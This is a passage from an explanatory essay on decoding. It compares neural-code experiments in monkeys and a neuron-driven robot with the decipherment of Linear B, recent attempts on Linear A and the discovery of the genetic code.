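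Trusting only the area where decoding works best doesn't help. In one fMRI study that Ritchie and colleagues cite, a classifier decoded the direction of motion with 86 per cent accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65 per cent from area MT. Yet most neurons in MT respond to a particular direction, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex. Failure to decode a feature is also unreliable evidence that an area doesn't represent it. Recordings from single neurons in macaques show that certain areas strongly represent face identity, but researchers could not decode it from fMRI scans of the same areas.

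A better test compares decoding with behaviour, especially mistakes. In another study that Ritchie and colleagues discuss, Williams and colleagues asked people to tell shapes apart. The shape's category could be decoded from early visual areas whether or not the person answered correctly, but it could be decoded from a later area, the lateral occipital complex, only when the answer was correct. This suggests that information in the later area guides the answers. This test can't be used on the robot, because it never makes a mistake.

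Ritchie and colleagues think even this is not enough, because an area can carry information that correlates with behaviour without driving it. They would rather tie decoding to a psychological model of how people use the information. One such model predicts that people will classify an object more slowly when the pattern of brain activity it evokes is close to the boundary between two categories, and experiments with fMRI and with magnetic recordings of the brain have confirmed this. Ritchie and colleagues consider such results promising but not sufficient.

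They are right that the dictum is false as a general rule, though how much a decoding result is worth varies from case to case. It depends on the ratio

P(decoding succeeds | the area represents the feature) / P(decoding succeeds | it does not)

If nearly every visual area carries some information about a feature, decoding will often succeed in areas that do not represent it. The ratio is then close to 1, and success is only weak evidence that an area represents the feature. Decoding is more interesting when it succeeds where there was no reason to expect the information. None of this matters for some purposes, such as moving a prosthetic arm, where engineers only need the decoder to work.

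### Changing a monkey's judgement

Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) went beyond decoding by stimulating neurons in a real brain. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes this experiment alongside lesion and recording studies of the same area, MT, where more than 90 per cent of neurons respond to a particular direction of motion.

The monkeys watched a cloud of moving dots. Some of the dots moved together in one direction and the rest appeared at random places. After one or two seconds the dots disappeared, two lights came on, and the monkey looked at one of them to report the direction. The monkey got a drink for a correct answer. The researchers defined the monkey's threshold as the percentage of dots that had to move together for the monkey to be right 82 per cent of the time.

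For the lesions, they injected a toxin that destroyed two or three square millimetres of MT on one side of the brain. Thresholds rose three- to eightfold in the opposite half of the visual field and did not change in the other half. The monkey judged the orientation of stationary stripes as well as before. It recovered within a week, partly because the lesion was small. These results show that MT contributes to judgements of motion, but as Newsome and colleagues point out, MT might have been supplying another area with a general stimulus that area needed to work.

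Their recordings were in effect a decoding study. They asked how well an observer would do the task by comparing the spike count of one MT neuron with that of an otherwise identical neuron that preferred the opposite direction. For one neuron, the observer's threshold was 4.4 per cent of the dots, slightly better than the monkey's 6.1 per cent. So the neuron carried enough information for the task, but the firing rate in the robot's culture also carried plenty of information about obstacles.

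For the stimulation experiment, the researchers placed an electrode among neurons that preferred the same direction and showed the dots in the part of the visual field that those neurons covered. On half of the trials, they passed a 10-microampere current through the electrode at 200 pulses a second while the dots were visible. The current biased the monkeys' judgements towards the direction that the stimulated neurons preferred. A general stimulus to some other area would probably not do this. The current also seems unlikely to have simply pushed the monkeys' eyes towards one of the lights, because it stopped when the dots disappeared and the lights came on, and the monkeys answered only after that.

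*Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of stimulation in the visual cortex, explains why it helps to stimulate neurons while the animal is watching something. The artificial signal should combine with the signal from the eyes, and the resulting activity may be closer to what the task normally produces.

This is strong evidence that the brain uses activity in MT to judge the direction of motion, but much weaker evidence about how that activity encodes direction. The pulses presumably add spikes and change their timing, so the result does not show whether the rest of the brain uses the number of spikes, their order or something else. The activity may also represent more than direction, because many MT neurons are sensitive to depth, through differences between the images in the two eyes. *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* reports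 stimulation at 102 sites in three monkeys, and the effect on judgements of direction depended on how strongly the neurons at a site were tuned to depth. Researchers have since intervened on other systems, including the fly's sense of heading and trained neural networks.

### Understanding a circuit well enough to change it

In *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, Gurushankar and Grover propose a definition of reverse engineering that includes interventions. They model a circuit as a network of nodes. Each node stores a value and updates it at every time step based on its own value, its neighbours' values and sometimes an outside input. A single intervention changes what one node computes at one time step.

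To count as having reverse engineered the circuit, an investigator must write a program that takes a desired kind of behaviour and returns the smallest set of interventions that produces it, or reports that no set within an agreed size does. The program can be at most M bits long, which prevents her from storing the effects of every possible intervention in a table and looking up the answer. Requiring the smallest set stops her from replacing the whole circuit with one she already understands.

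Gurushankar and Grover use the brain's reward circuit to show why this is a demanding standard. Suppose a hotspot that strengthens the response to an addictive stimulus sends out a signal of 10, and a coldspot that weakens it sends out a signal C. Both signals go to two other areas, and a doctor wants to reduce the response in each area to 8. If both areas subtract C from 10, she can do this with one intervention, by setting C to 2 at its source. But if the second area divides 10 by C, C must be 1.25 there and 2 in the first area, so she has to intervene in two places. In both cases, raising C lowers the response in both areas, so she can't choose the right treatment just by knowing which signals rise and fall together.

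Gurushankar and Grover also prove that no program can reverse engineer every circuit of this kind if the nodes can store infinitely many different values, even with no limit on M and complete knowledge of the circuit. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property. If the nodes can store only finitely many values, the problem is solvable in principle. Even in the infinite case, reverse engineering a particular circuit may still be possible, and they solve several small circuits.

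A weakness of the definition is that a minimal intervention can bypass the code. The easiest way to make the robot turn the wrong way is to swap the two motor commands at the last step. Someone who believed in the rate code would think of this as quickly as someone who knew about the order of the spikes. Passing the test therefore shows very little about what the spikes represent, unless investigators include behaviours that can only be produced by changing how the program reads them.

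### Whether a brain has one true code

Marom and colleagues expected biologists to object that their robot was a single, rather esoteric example. One example is enough to refute the idea that an accurate decoder must have found the code the system uses, but it cannot show how often decoders find the wrong code.

Ehud Ahissar, who reviewed the article, raised a more interesting objection, which Marom and colleagues discuss in print. He compared the rival codes to Newton's and Einstein's theories of physics. Both theories predict many things well, but Einstein's applies more widely, and physicists can design an experiment in which Newton's fails. He argued that a hard enough test of the robot should likewise rule out the code that applies less widely.

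Some evidence already suggests that it would. When Shahaf and colleagues stimulated a culture at several frequencies, the total number of spikes changed a great deal, but the order still identified the site. A decoder trained on firing rates at one frequency might well fail at another. Marom and colleagues accept that harder tests could reveal the robot's design principle, even if it beat the alternatives only narrowly. But they doubt that this applies to biology. Evolution did not design brains, and they suggest that an evolved system may have no single design principle, in which case different models might perform best under different extreme conditions.

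In the terms used earlier, Ahissar describes underdetermination, which more evidence can resolve, while Marom and colleagues raise the possibility of indeterminacy. Studying the robot can't settle which applies, because the robot was designed. But even a brain that nobody designed has consumers. Whether a particular neuron responds to the number of spikes it receives or to their order is a fact about that neuron, and experimenters can investigate it by changing one and not the other. They may find that one group of neurons responds to the number and another to the order of the same spikes. The brain as a whole would then have no single code, though there could still be a definite answer for each consumer.

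## Linear B, a designed system whose key was lost

Linear B is a script that palace scribes in Crete and mainland Greece wrote on clay more than three thousand years ago. The scribes agreed on which sign stood for which sound, so each tablet still had a definite reading after the palaces fell and people forgot the agreement. The archaeologist Arthur Evans began digging up large numbers of tablets at Knossos in 1900, and Michael Ventris, an English architect, worked out how to read them in 1952.

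Someone who studied the Linear B tablets in 1940 had no key, or record of what the signs represented. But they knew that people had designed the script, so a key had once existed and there was a correct reading to find. Someone who studies a brain today also lacks a key, and can't assume that one ever existed or that there is a correct reading, because nobody designed the brain.

### From a count of signs to a grid

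Chadwick (1958), in *The Decipherment of Linear B*, describes the work partly from his correspondence with Ventris. Small vertical bars on the tablets separate groups of two to eight signs. Other signs stand alone before a numeral, and many of these are recognisable pictures, such as a horse, a wheel or a sword. About 89 different signs occur in the groups, or 87 according to the University of Cambridge's *The Decipherment Process*. Alphabets rarely have more than about 32 signs, and a script with one sign per word needs thousands. Syllabaries are closer in size. Japanese has one with 48 signs, and a later script from Cyprus, deciphered in the 1870s, has 54. So each sign in the groups probably stood for a syllable, either a vowel alone or a consonant and a vowel.

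Even counting the signs was difficult, because someone who can't read a script can't easily tell two signs from one sign in two people's handwriting. Emmett Bennett, an American scholar, settled most of these cases by comparing examples. He had no record like the one the 6502's designers wrote of which of its states count, so he had to work out from the clay tablets which differences between marks mattered.

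Scholars could also tell what many tablets were about without knowing how to pronounce any of the words. If each word in a list came before the picture for a man and the numeral 1, the words were men's names. A word before the sum at the bottom of a tablet meant "total".

In the 1940s Alice Kober, a classicist at Brooklyn College, showed that the word for "total" had one form for men and some animals and another for women and other animals, which was evidence of grammatical gender. She also found words with two longer variants, now known as "Kober's triplets". Here is a set of this kind, using the numbers that scholars have given the signs:

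- 08-73-30-12
- 08-73-30-41-36
- 08-73-30-41-57

Kober interpreted such changes as inflection, meaning that a word's ending varies with its grammatical role. The University of Cambridge uses the Italian words for "good", *buono* and *buona*, to show how inflection can reveal signs that share a consonant. Written in syllables, the words would be bu-o-no and bu-o-na, so their last signs differ but both contain an n. By the same reasoning, signs 12 and 41 probably share a consonant, whatever it is. Kober made little progress on the signs themselves before she died in 1950. In *Charting the Unknown*, Wheeler studied a phonetic chart from Kober's notebook and found only 20 signs on it, ten of which Kober had published.

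Ventris extended the method to most of the script. Signs 08 and 38 were common at the beginnings of words and rare elsewhere, as plain vowels would be, because a vowel inside a word usually shares a sign with the consonant before it. Masculine and feminine endings helped him find signs with the same vowel. The Latin words *bonus* and *servus*, for example, would end in different signs in a syllabary, but both signs would contain a u. He also used scribes' mistakes. One scribe had begun a name with sign 38, then corrected it to 28, so the two signs probably sounded alike.

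By September 1951 Ventris had arranged the signs in a grid of 15 rows and five columns. Signs in the same row shared a consonant and signs in the same column shared a vowel, but he did not know which consonants and vowels they were. These are some of the entries from his version of February 1952:

| | Vowel I | Vowel II | Vowel V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consonant VI | 37 | 05 | 66 |
| Consonant VII | 41 | 12 | 31 |
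| Consonant VIII | 30 | 52 | 06 |

A grid like this removes most of the uncertainty before anyone knows a single sound. There are 75! ways to pair 75 signs with 75 syllables, or about 2³⁶³. With a complete and correct grid, the only remaining step is to assign sounds to its 15 rows and 5 columns, and there are 15! × 5! ways to do that, or about 2⁴⁷. Ventris's grid had gaps and mistakes, so it left more possibilities.

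### Place names and a tripod

In June 1952 Ventris tried assigning sounds to the rows and columns. He supposed that sign 08 was *a*, because so many words began with it. Sign 06 looked like the Cypriot sign for *na* and sign 37 like the one for *ti*, so he took row VIII to be *n* and column I to be *i*. That made sign 30 *ni*. He also guessed that the triplets were place names with their adjectives, like "Athens" and "Athenian".

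Records from Knossos might well mention its harbour, Amnisos, which a syllabary of this kind would spell a-mi-ni-so. Ventris therefore looked for a word with 08 first and 30 third, and found one suitable candidate, 08-73-30-12. If this is Amnisos, 73 is *mi*, which fits because he had already put 73 in the column he now took to be i. Sign 12 is *so*, which makes row VII s and column II o. Sign 52 then has to be *no*, so another common word, 70-52-12, ends in o-no-so and is very likely Knossos.

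These names did not show that the language was Greek, since Greeks could have adopted them from earlier inhabitants, just as the English kept Celtic river names. The word for "total" was better evidence. One of its forms is 05-12. Sign 05 is in the same row as 37 (*ti*) and the same column as 12 (*so*), so it has to be *to*, and the word is *to-so*. In Greek, *tosos* (older *tossos*) means "so much". Scholars already knew the meaning of the word on the tablets from the sums there, and Ventris could not adjust its sound to fit because the grid fixed it.

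Ventris had expected the tablets' language to be related to Etruscan, an ancient language of Italy. He called his note on the Greek readings "a frivolous digression" and warned that the readings might soon lead to absurdities. But on 1 July he told BBC radio listeners that the tablets were in Greek.

A reasonable objection was that the spelling rules Ventris had to assume are loose, because the script leaves out many consonants and uses one sign for *ko*, *kho* and *go*. For instance, he read the word for "boy" as ko-wo and took it to stand for *korwos*. Each such liberty lets a spelling match more Greek words, which raises the risk of finding Greek by accident. Palaima (2020) describes a later critic, Young, who dismissed the signs' multiple values as a false construction that kept up an illusion of decipherment.

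The best evidence for the decipherment is a tablet that Ventris did not use to produce it. Carl Blegen's excavation at Pylos uncovered the tablet in 1952, and scholars checked the decipherment against it the next year. With Ventris's sound values, its first word reads ti-ri-po-de, or *tripode*, Greek for "two tripods". The picture and numeral that follow, a three-legged vessel and a 2, match this reading.

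If a wrong mapping had given each of the four signs one of 60 syllables at random, the chance of getting ti-ri-po-de would have been 1 in 60⁴, or about 1 in 13 million. This figure exaggerates the evidence, because other spellings would have impressed people too, and the tripods are famous partly because they were the most striking match among many words. But even if a thousand spellings would have been as impressive, the chance of getting one of them would have been only about 1 in 13,000.

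The decipherment is still incomplete. According to Judson, in *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B*, Ventris had values for about two-thirds of the signs when he made his broadcast, and nearly one-sixth still lack a secure value, many because they are too rare. This is a clear case of underdetermination, since the scribes knew what these signs stood for and we might find out from more tablets.

### How much text is enough

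In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much enciphered text it takes, on average, to leave only one plausible solution. He called this the unicity distance:

U = H(K) / D

H(K) is the entropy of the key, the solver's uncertainty about it in bits. D is the redundancy of the language, the difference between the information each letter could carry and what it does carry.

In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another. There are 26! possible keys, so if all are equally likely, H(K) is log₂(26!), or about 88 bits. A letter could carry log₂(26), or 4.7 bits, if every sequence of letters were equally likely. English letters carry only about 1.5 bits each, because spelling, grammar and sense make many letters predictable. This leaves a redundancy of 3.2 bits, so

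U = 88 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

We divide because each extra letter is another chance for a wrong key to produce nonsense. A wrong key turns a message of N letters into more or less random text, which has a probability of about 2^(−DN) of looking like English. The expected number of wrong keys that produce English-looking text is therefore about 2^(H(K) − DN). For 20 letters that is about 20 million, though many of these keys differ only in letters the message doesn't use. At 28 letters it falls below one, and at 40 it is about a trillionth.

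The formula assumes that the solver knows the type of cipher and has time to try every key. If the cipher can shift each letter by a different amount and the key is as long as the message, WNAIW could be RIVER, WATER or any other five-letter word. F. G. Gordon, who tried to read Linear B as Basque in 1931, allowed himself even more freedom. Chadwick reports that Gordon read the signs in whichever direction suited him, turned one tablet upside down, and translated some inventories as elegiac poems.

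Above all, the solver has to know the language, because otherwise she can't tell a sensible message from nonsense. In about 1950 the German scholar Ernst Sittig assumed that the language of Linear B was related to an unknown one in some Cypriot inscriptions. He matched the signs of the two scripts by shape and frequency, and considered 14 of his identifications certain, but only three were right. In *A Lesson in Cryptanalysis*, by contrast, a codebreaker describes deciding early on that the language was Greek or something close to it. After two or three months of preparation, he says, breaking the "cipher" took minutes and most of the solution took days. He published after Ventris, so he already had good reason to make the right assumption.

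Ventris did not know the language when he built his grid. He relied on regularities that almost any inflected language would produce, and he identified the language from the solution. Shannon's formula doesn't cover cases where the language is unknown, so mathematicians need other assumptions to say when a mapping is unique.

### Linear A, where the language is missing

Linear B developed from Linear A, an older Cretan script used from about 1800 to 1450 BC. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026) reports that the scripts share 60 syllabic signs, and that another 13 signs in Linear A have no accepted sound. Scholars can apply the sound values of many Linear B signs to their Linear A counterparts. *Greek-Like Elements in Linear A* treats these values as most secure where a sign has a similar shape in both scripts and also occurs in matching groups of signs. Specialists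 can therefore pronounce much of a Linear A text, at least roughly, without knowing what it means.

Here most of the key is available, but the language is unknown. The surviving texts come to about 7,500 characters, according to Creatives Unite's *Cracking the code*. In theory, this would be plenty if the language were known. Even with no sound values and only one bit of redundancy per sign, the formula requires about 363 signs for a syllabary of 75, a twentieth of what survives. But nobody can calculate this redundancy, D, for an unknown language. *Reconstruction of Geometric and Structural Aspects of Undeciphered Messages by Information-theoretic Methods* (2026), which looks for structure in another Cretan text, the Phaistos Disk, makes the related point that the entropy of the visible signs is not the entropy rate of the source that produced them.

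Elizabeth Barber, who wrote a 1974 book on decipherment, says in Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A* that there is still too little text for a provable solution if the language is unrelated to any known one or works like a Semitic language. In Semitic languages, the consonants carry a word's basic meaning and the vowels change with the grammar. In Arabic, for example, *kataba* means "he wrote" and *kutiba* means "it was written". A syllabary would spell them ka-ta-ba and ku-ti-ba, which share only the last sign, so the relationship that Kober exploited would be much harder to see.

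The most publicised recent attempt proposes this kind of language. In June 2026 Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, claimed that Linear A records an extinct Semitic language. AI Clambake, whose writer knows him socially, reported that experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claim, and it was still under review in July. Mint's *Cracking the code*, which also appeared in Creatives Unite, says that Di Mino first guessed that one word in a prayer came from a root meaning "to dwell". He used programs written with AI to test the idea on the other texts, and arrived at values for 40 signs and a lexicon of 408 words.

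With only 7,500 characters to work from, almost any hypothesis will produce scattered matches, as the article in Creatives Unite warns. A long list of translations is therefore weak evidence, particularly if Di Mino chose the meanings to suit the texts. His values would be much more convincing if they made sense of a newly found tablet with a clear picture beside the word, as Ventris's did.

Woods and Jemelka, who are also working outside academia with AI tools, are attempting less. They report results on the layout and arithmetic of the accounts and some possible names, but no translation. Machine methods have succeeded most clearly on scripts that people had already deciphered. *Rerouting Connection* (2025) cites work on Linear B and on Ugaritic, a Semitic language from ancient Syria, and notes that both had known descendants. Computers can test a guess against every surviving text very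 quickly, but no computational method has yet produced an accepted reading of Linear A.

### What the scribes made safe to assume

The decipherers could expect a limited set of distinct signs, because scribes had to be able to tell one another's signs apart. Investigators can't generally assume the same of biological systems. Spikes are distinct events, but a brain need not sort them into a fixed list of patterns, and the direction of motion that neurons in area MT respond to varies continuously. Some biological systems do have discrete parts, but investigators have to establish this in each case.

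The decipherers also assumed that the signs recorded a language, so they could look for grammar and, once they recognised the language as Greek, draw on a large body of evidence from outside the tablets. That assumption isn't always safe, even for signs people made. Scholars still dispute whether the signs on ancient Indus Valley seals record a language at all, and *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment* (2026) argues that the usual statistics cannot reveal what signs stand for. There is even less reason to expect a brain's activity to spell out sentences in a language that someone could learn from other sources.

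Scribes at Knossos and Pylos used the same system, so Ventris could combine evidence from both places. They sometimes spelled the same word differently. The word for coriander is 70-53-57-14-52 at Knossos and 70-53-25-01-06 at Pylos, but the grid showed that 14 and 01 shared a consonant, as did 52 and 06. The neuron cultures that can steer Marom and colleagues' robot have no such shared system. Each culture grows its own connections, so the firing order that indicates an obstacle on the left in one may not indicate it in another. Related animals may share a code because they share genes and develop similarly, but experimenters have to check whether they do.

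Assumptions about subject matter carry over best to systems nobody designed. Before he found any tablets in Crete, Evans had reasoned that a rich palace must have kept accounts, and most of the tablets turned out to be lists of people, animals and goods. A biologist can similarly expect an animal to have states that concern food, mates and predators. But this reasoning gives only the general topic, which is not enough to decide whether a state represents danger or an expanding dark shape.

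The tablets contain evidence of what scribes counted as a mistake. The scribe who replaced sign 38 with 28 was correcting his spelling by a standard he shared with other scribes. An animal may correct its movements when something goes wrong, but no one set a standard for what its neurons should represent.

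## The genetic code, a natural mapping that was fully identified

The genetic code is the rule by which cells turn a sequence of bases in DNA or RNA into a sequence of amino acids in a protein. Biologists worked out almost all of it between 1961 and 1966. Unlike Linear B, it did not come from a convention that people had agreed on and later forgotten. It is the clearest case of people recovering a complete mapping that nobody designed.

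Proteins are chains of amino acids, mostly of twenty common kinds. DNA is a chain of four kinds of base, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. To make a protein, a cell copies a stretch of DNA into RNA, a similar molecule with U in place of T, and reads the RNA in groups of three bases called codons. Of the 64 possible codons, 61 stand for amino acids and three mark the end of the protein. GAA stands for glutamic acid in nearly every organism.

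When James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, nobody knew how many bases it took to specify an amino acid, or which bases specified each one. For the next eight years, theorists tried to work out the code by asking what a good code would look like.

### Three codes that gave exactly twenty

The physicist George Gamow proposed the first code later that year. *Discovery of Proteomic Code with mRNA Assisted Protein Folding* describes how he thought that the bases along a groove of the double helix formed cavities of different shapes, and that each amino acid fitted into one of them. Each cavity was a diamond with a base at each corner. The left and right corners held a pair of bases that joined the two strands. A always pairs with T and G with C, so there were two possible pairs, ignoring order. The top and bottom corners could hold any two bases, which gave ten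 combinations, again ignoring order. Two times ten gives twenty kinds of cavity, one for each amino acid.

Gamow had little reason to be sure that twenty was the right number. According to *The Roots of Bioinformatics*, his first list of amino acids included some rare ones and left out some that belonged. After Gamow wrote to them, Watson and Crick drew up the list that biologists still use.

His code also restricted which amino acids could be neighbours. Adjacent diamonds share bases, so four bases in a row would determine two amino acids. There are only 256 sequences of four bases but 400 ordered pairs of amino acids, so at least 144 pairs could never occur. The proteins that chemists had analysed showed few if any such restrictions. Changing one base should also have altered two or more adjacent amino acids, but mutations typically alter one.

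By 1955 Gamow and his collaborator Martynas Yčas had proposed a different code, in which triplets did not overlap and the order of the bases within a triplet made no difference. This again gives twenty combinations, four with three identical bases, twelve with two alike, and four with three different bases.

Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956), in *Comma-less Codes*, derived the same number in a third way. They wrote the note for the RNA Tie Club, an informal group of scientists, and published the idea a year later as *Codes Without Commas*. Nothing in the backbone of RNA marks where one codon ends and the next begins, so GACCUG could be read as GAC CUG, or as the end of one codon, then ACC, then the start of another. They supposed that some triplets stood for amino acids and the rest were nonsense, and that a message read from the wrong starting point would contain only nonsense triplets.

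This requirement limits how many triplets can make sense. AAA can't, because two of them in a row would be AAAAAA, which also contains AAA starting at the second base and at the third. The same goes for CCC, GGG and UUU. The other 60 triplets form 20 sets of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC, in which moving the first base to the end turns one triplet into the next. Only one member of each set can make sense, because ACGACG contains the other two. So the largest possible number of meaningful triplets is

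(64 − 4) / 3 = 20

Crick and colleagues also showed that a code could reach this limit. In one such code, the bases are numbered from 1 to 4, and a triplet makes sense if its middle number is higher than its first and at least as high as its last. Exactly twenty triplets meet this rule. If someone starts reading one base late, each triplet consists of the middle and last numbers of one codon and the first number of the next. It would make sense only if the last number were higher than the middle one, which the rule forbids. Starting two bases late also produces triplets that don't make sense, for a similar reason. *'Genetic Coding' Reconsidered* (Stegmann, 2015) reports that Crick and colleagues calculated that there were 288 codes of this kind.

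Three incompatible codes had now produced exactly twenty, so at least two of the matches had to be coincidences. That should have made everyone less impressed by the third match, though the argument is lovely and it's easy to see why people hoped it was true. Crick and colleagues were fairly cautious. They opened the note with Francis Bacon's warning that nature is subtler than argument, and ended by saying that "in any case it makes a nice problem".

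They had also mentioned the correct but less interesting explanation, that the cell starts at one end and works along in order. They had no evidence for or against it, so they developed the other idea.

### Adding bases three at a time

In *General Nature of the Genetic Code for Proteins*, Crick, Barnett and colleagues (1961) found evidence that the code is read in groups of three bases, without knowing what any codon stood for. They studied mutations that they believed added or removed a base in the DNA of T4, a virus that infects bacteria. They sorted these mutations into two classes, plus and minus, by testing mutants in pairs. They could not sequence DNA to see which class had the extra base, but their argument works either way.

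An English sentence of three-letter words shows what they expected to happen, with X as the extra letter:

| Change | Reading in threes |
|---|---|
| None | SHE SAW HIM HIT THE BIG RED CAR |
| One extra letter | SHE XSA WHI MHI TTH EBI GRE DCA R |
| Three extra letters | SHE XSA XWH IXM HIT THE BIG RED CAR |

If a message is read in three-letter words, one extra letter garbles every word after it. A second leaves the reading out of step, but a third restores it, and only the words in between stay garbled. In his Nobel lecture, *On the Genetic Code*, Crick (1963) reports that the virus's gene behaved in the same way. One or two "plus" mutations, the counterpart of extra letters, made the gene completely inactive, but three, suitably chosen, left it with some activity. His colleagues then found that the gene did not work with sets of four or five, but did with a set of six.

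This is also evidence against the comma-free code. Between the first and third extra bases, the cell reads from the wrong place. If the code were comma-free, nearly every triplet in that stretch would be nonsense. Yet the virus could still make a partly working protein.

The experiment did not let Crick completely exclude codons of six or nine bases. If each mutation had added two bases, for example, three mutations would have added six. Like Ventris's grid, the experiment revealed the structure of the mapping before anyone knew any of its values.

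### Writing messages for the cell to read

The first value came from Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei, who weren't code theorists. They had an extract of the bacterium *E. coli* that could still make proteins in a test tube when someone added RNA. Nirenberg and Matthaei (1961) added poly-U, an artificial RNA in which every base was U, to a series of tubes of the extract, each with a different radioactive amino acid. The Scientist recounts that the new protein was radioactive when the labelled amino acid was phenylalanine. The extract had translated a string of Us into a chain of phenylalanine.

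In *The RNA code*, Caskey and Leder describe how Nirenberg announced the result to a small audience in Moscow that year, then again to the whole congress at Crick's urging.

Poly-U contained the first codon anyone tested, and the result ruled out the comma-free code, although it did not by itself show that the codon was three bases long. When a codon of two or more identical bases is repeated, it can also be read starting from a different base, so under a comma-free code a string of Us should have been nonsense throughout. *A role for circular code properties in translation* cites this result as the main reason biologists abandoned the idea.

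The extract might not have been behaving like a cell. It did make mistakes, such as adding a smaller amount of leucine in response to poly-U, and Crick worried that some codons might be ambiguous. But protein synthesis in the extract needed the same components as in living cells, and the same inhibitors stopped it. The codons inferred from the extract also agreed fairly well with the changes that mutations cause in proteins. Crick thought it very unlikely that the whole thing was an artefact.

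Next, RNA made only of C gave a chain of proline, and RNA made only of A gave a chain of lysine. The work then became harder because the available enzyme joined different bases in random order. *Understanding biochemistry* reports that RNA with A and C in random order gave chains containing six amino acids: asparagine, glutamine, histidine, lysine, proline and threonine.

The proportions gave clues to the composition of each codon. Suppose A is five times as common as C in the mixture. AAA, which encodes lysine, should then occur five times as often as each of AAC, ACA and CAA. An amino acid that appears a fifth as often as lysine, such as asparagine or glutamine, probably has a codon with two As and a C. But this method doesn't show the order of the bases, so it can't be used to work out which of the two has the codon AAC and which has CAA.

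Nirenberg and Philip Leder solved much of this problem in 1964 with messages one codon long. Small molecules called transfer RNAs bring amino acids to the ribosome, which assembles them into proteins. A single triplet was enough to make a ribosome bind the matching transfer RNA. Nirenberg and Leder added transfer RNAs loaded with a radioactive amino acid, caught the ribosomes on a filter, and measured the radioactivity left on it. Nirenberg's handwritten chart of results lists the 64 triplets down the side and the twenty transfer RNA preparations, one for each amino acid, across the top, for a total of 1,280 combinations.

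Some triplets gave weak or confusing results. The chemist Har Gobind Khorana studied these by synthesising longer RNA with a known repeating sequence. Read in threes, ACACAC... alternates between ACA and CAC wherever one starts, and it produces a chain that alternates between threonine and histidine, but this doesn't show which codon goes with which amino acid. A second sequence, CAACAA..., resolves this. Depending on the starting point, the extract reads it entirely as CAA, AAC or ACA, and produces chains of glutamine, asparagine or threonine. The only codon that appears in both experiments is ACA, and the only amino acid that appears in both is threonine, so ACA must stand for threonine, and CAC for histidine.

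R&D World's *Crick Papers Added to NLM Profiles in Science Site* dates the full solution of the code to 1966. This is slightly early, because geneticists identified UGA as the last of the three stop codons in 1967.

All this was possible because the investigators could make any RNA message they liked and have the cell's own machinery translate it. In the terms used for Marom and colleagues' robot, that machinery was the consumer, and they had it in a test tube. They could therefore test which feature of the RNA it used instead of guessing from correlations. If a hypothesis about a codon was wrong, the resulting protein would differ from the one predicted.

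The code was also easier to identify because a codon normally stands for the same amino acid whatever its neighbours are. There are 21⁶⁴ (more than 10⁸⁴) ways to assign 64 codons to twenty amino acids and "stop", but researchers could find the right one by working out each codon separately. If each codon's meaning had also depended on the codon before it, they would have had to work out 4,096 pairs of codons.

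By 1962, Crick saw that the genetic code might be a series of historical accidents. He argued that if the code had a logical basis, even poor evidence about a few codons could help someone deduce the rest. Otherwise, there was little sense in guessing, and each codon's meaning had to be proved separately. Theorists had been trying to avoid that work, which was tedious but entirely feasible.

### Why UCG means serine

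In the first code Gamow proposed, amino acids touched the bases that specified them, so a good enough chemist could in principle have worked out the mapping from their shapes. In a real cell, a transfer RNA links the amino acid to the bases, so the two don't touch. Three bases at one end of the transfer RNA, called the anticodon, pair with a codon, and an enzyme attaches an amino acid to the other end. Which amino acid goes with a codon therefore depends on which transfer RNAs the cell has and how its enzymes load them.

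In *On the Theoretical Role of "Genetic Coding"*, Godfrey-Smith (2000) calls the genetic code arbitrary in the sense that nothing about an amino acid's own chemistry makes it correspond to a particular triplet. He adds that this is controversial. The best evidence for it is that cells can use other codes.

Some bacteria already depart from the standard genetic code. Parks, Chaumeil and colleagues (2026), in *Stop codon reassignment to tryptophan in members of the bacterial phylum Actinomycetota*, examined 34 bacterial genomes from the faeces of horses, primates and other mammals. These bacteria appear to read UGA, normally a stop codon, as tryptophan. The evidence comes from their genomes, where UGA occurs at positions that hold tryptophan in related proteins. The genomes also include a matching transfer RNA and lack the protein that would normally end the chain at UGA. Parks and colleagues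 infer that the change happened at least twice in this group, and biologists had already found it in three other phyla.

Engineers have made larger changes on purpose. A laboratory in Cambridge built a strain of *E. coli* called Syn61 by replacing two serine codons, UCG and UCA, and one stop codon in its genome with synonyms. In *Sense Codon Reassignment Enables Viral Resistance and Encoded Polymer Synthesis*, Robertson, Funke and colleagues describe how they then deleted the molecules that read those codons, which left the codons with no meaning.

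In *Genetic Code-Locking Confers Stable Virus Resistance to a Recoded Organism*, Zürcher, Dickson and colleagues (2025) gave codons new meanings in bacteria. The codon UCG normally encodes serine. They took transfer RNAs for other amino acids and changed the anticodon to CGA, which pairs with UCG because the two molecules run in opposite directions. They also put UCG into the gene for a fluorescent protein. If the bacteria glowed, a transfer RNA had read the codon, and a mass spectrometer could show which amino acid it had added. Of 39 altered transfer RNAs, 22 read UCG, and 19 of those still added their usual amino acid.

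Together with earlier results, this means that UCG can stand for any of ten amino acids besides serine, and UCA for any of six, which makes 60 different codes. Most of the new transfer RNAs work rather poorly, so these codes are not all equally practical. Still, replacing the transfer RNA is enough to change what the same codon stands for.

Viral genes follow the standard code, so a cell that can't read UCG can't make the virus's proteins. Some viruses get round this by carrying a gene for a transfer RNA that reads UCG as serine. If the cell already reads UCG as, say, histidine, the two transfer RNAs compete, and the virus's proteins end up with a mixture of serine and histidine at the UCG positions.

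This also suggests why codes rarely change. A cell that began reading UCG as histidine would alter every protein whose gene contained UCG. Crick (1968) proposed that early organisms coded for only a few amino acids and added others when they gave an advantage, until the code "became frozen in its present form". Researchers avoided altering Syn61's proteins in this way by first removing UCG from its whole genome.

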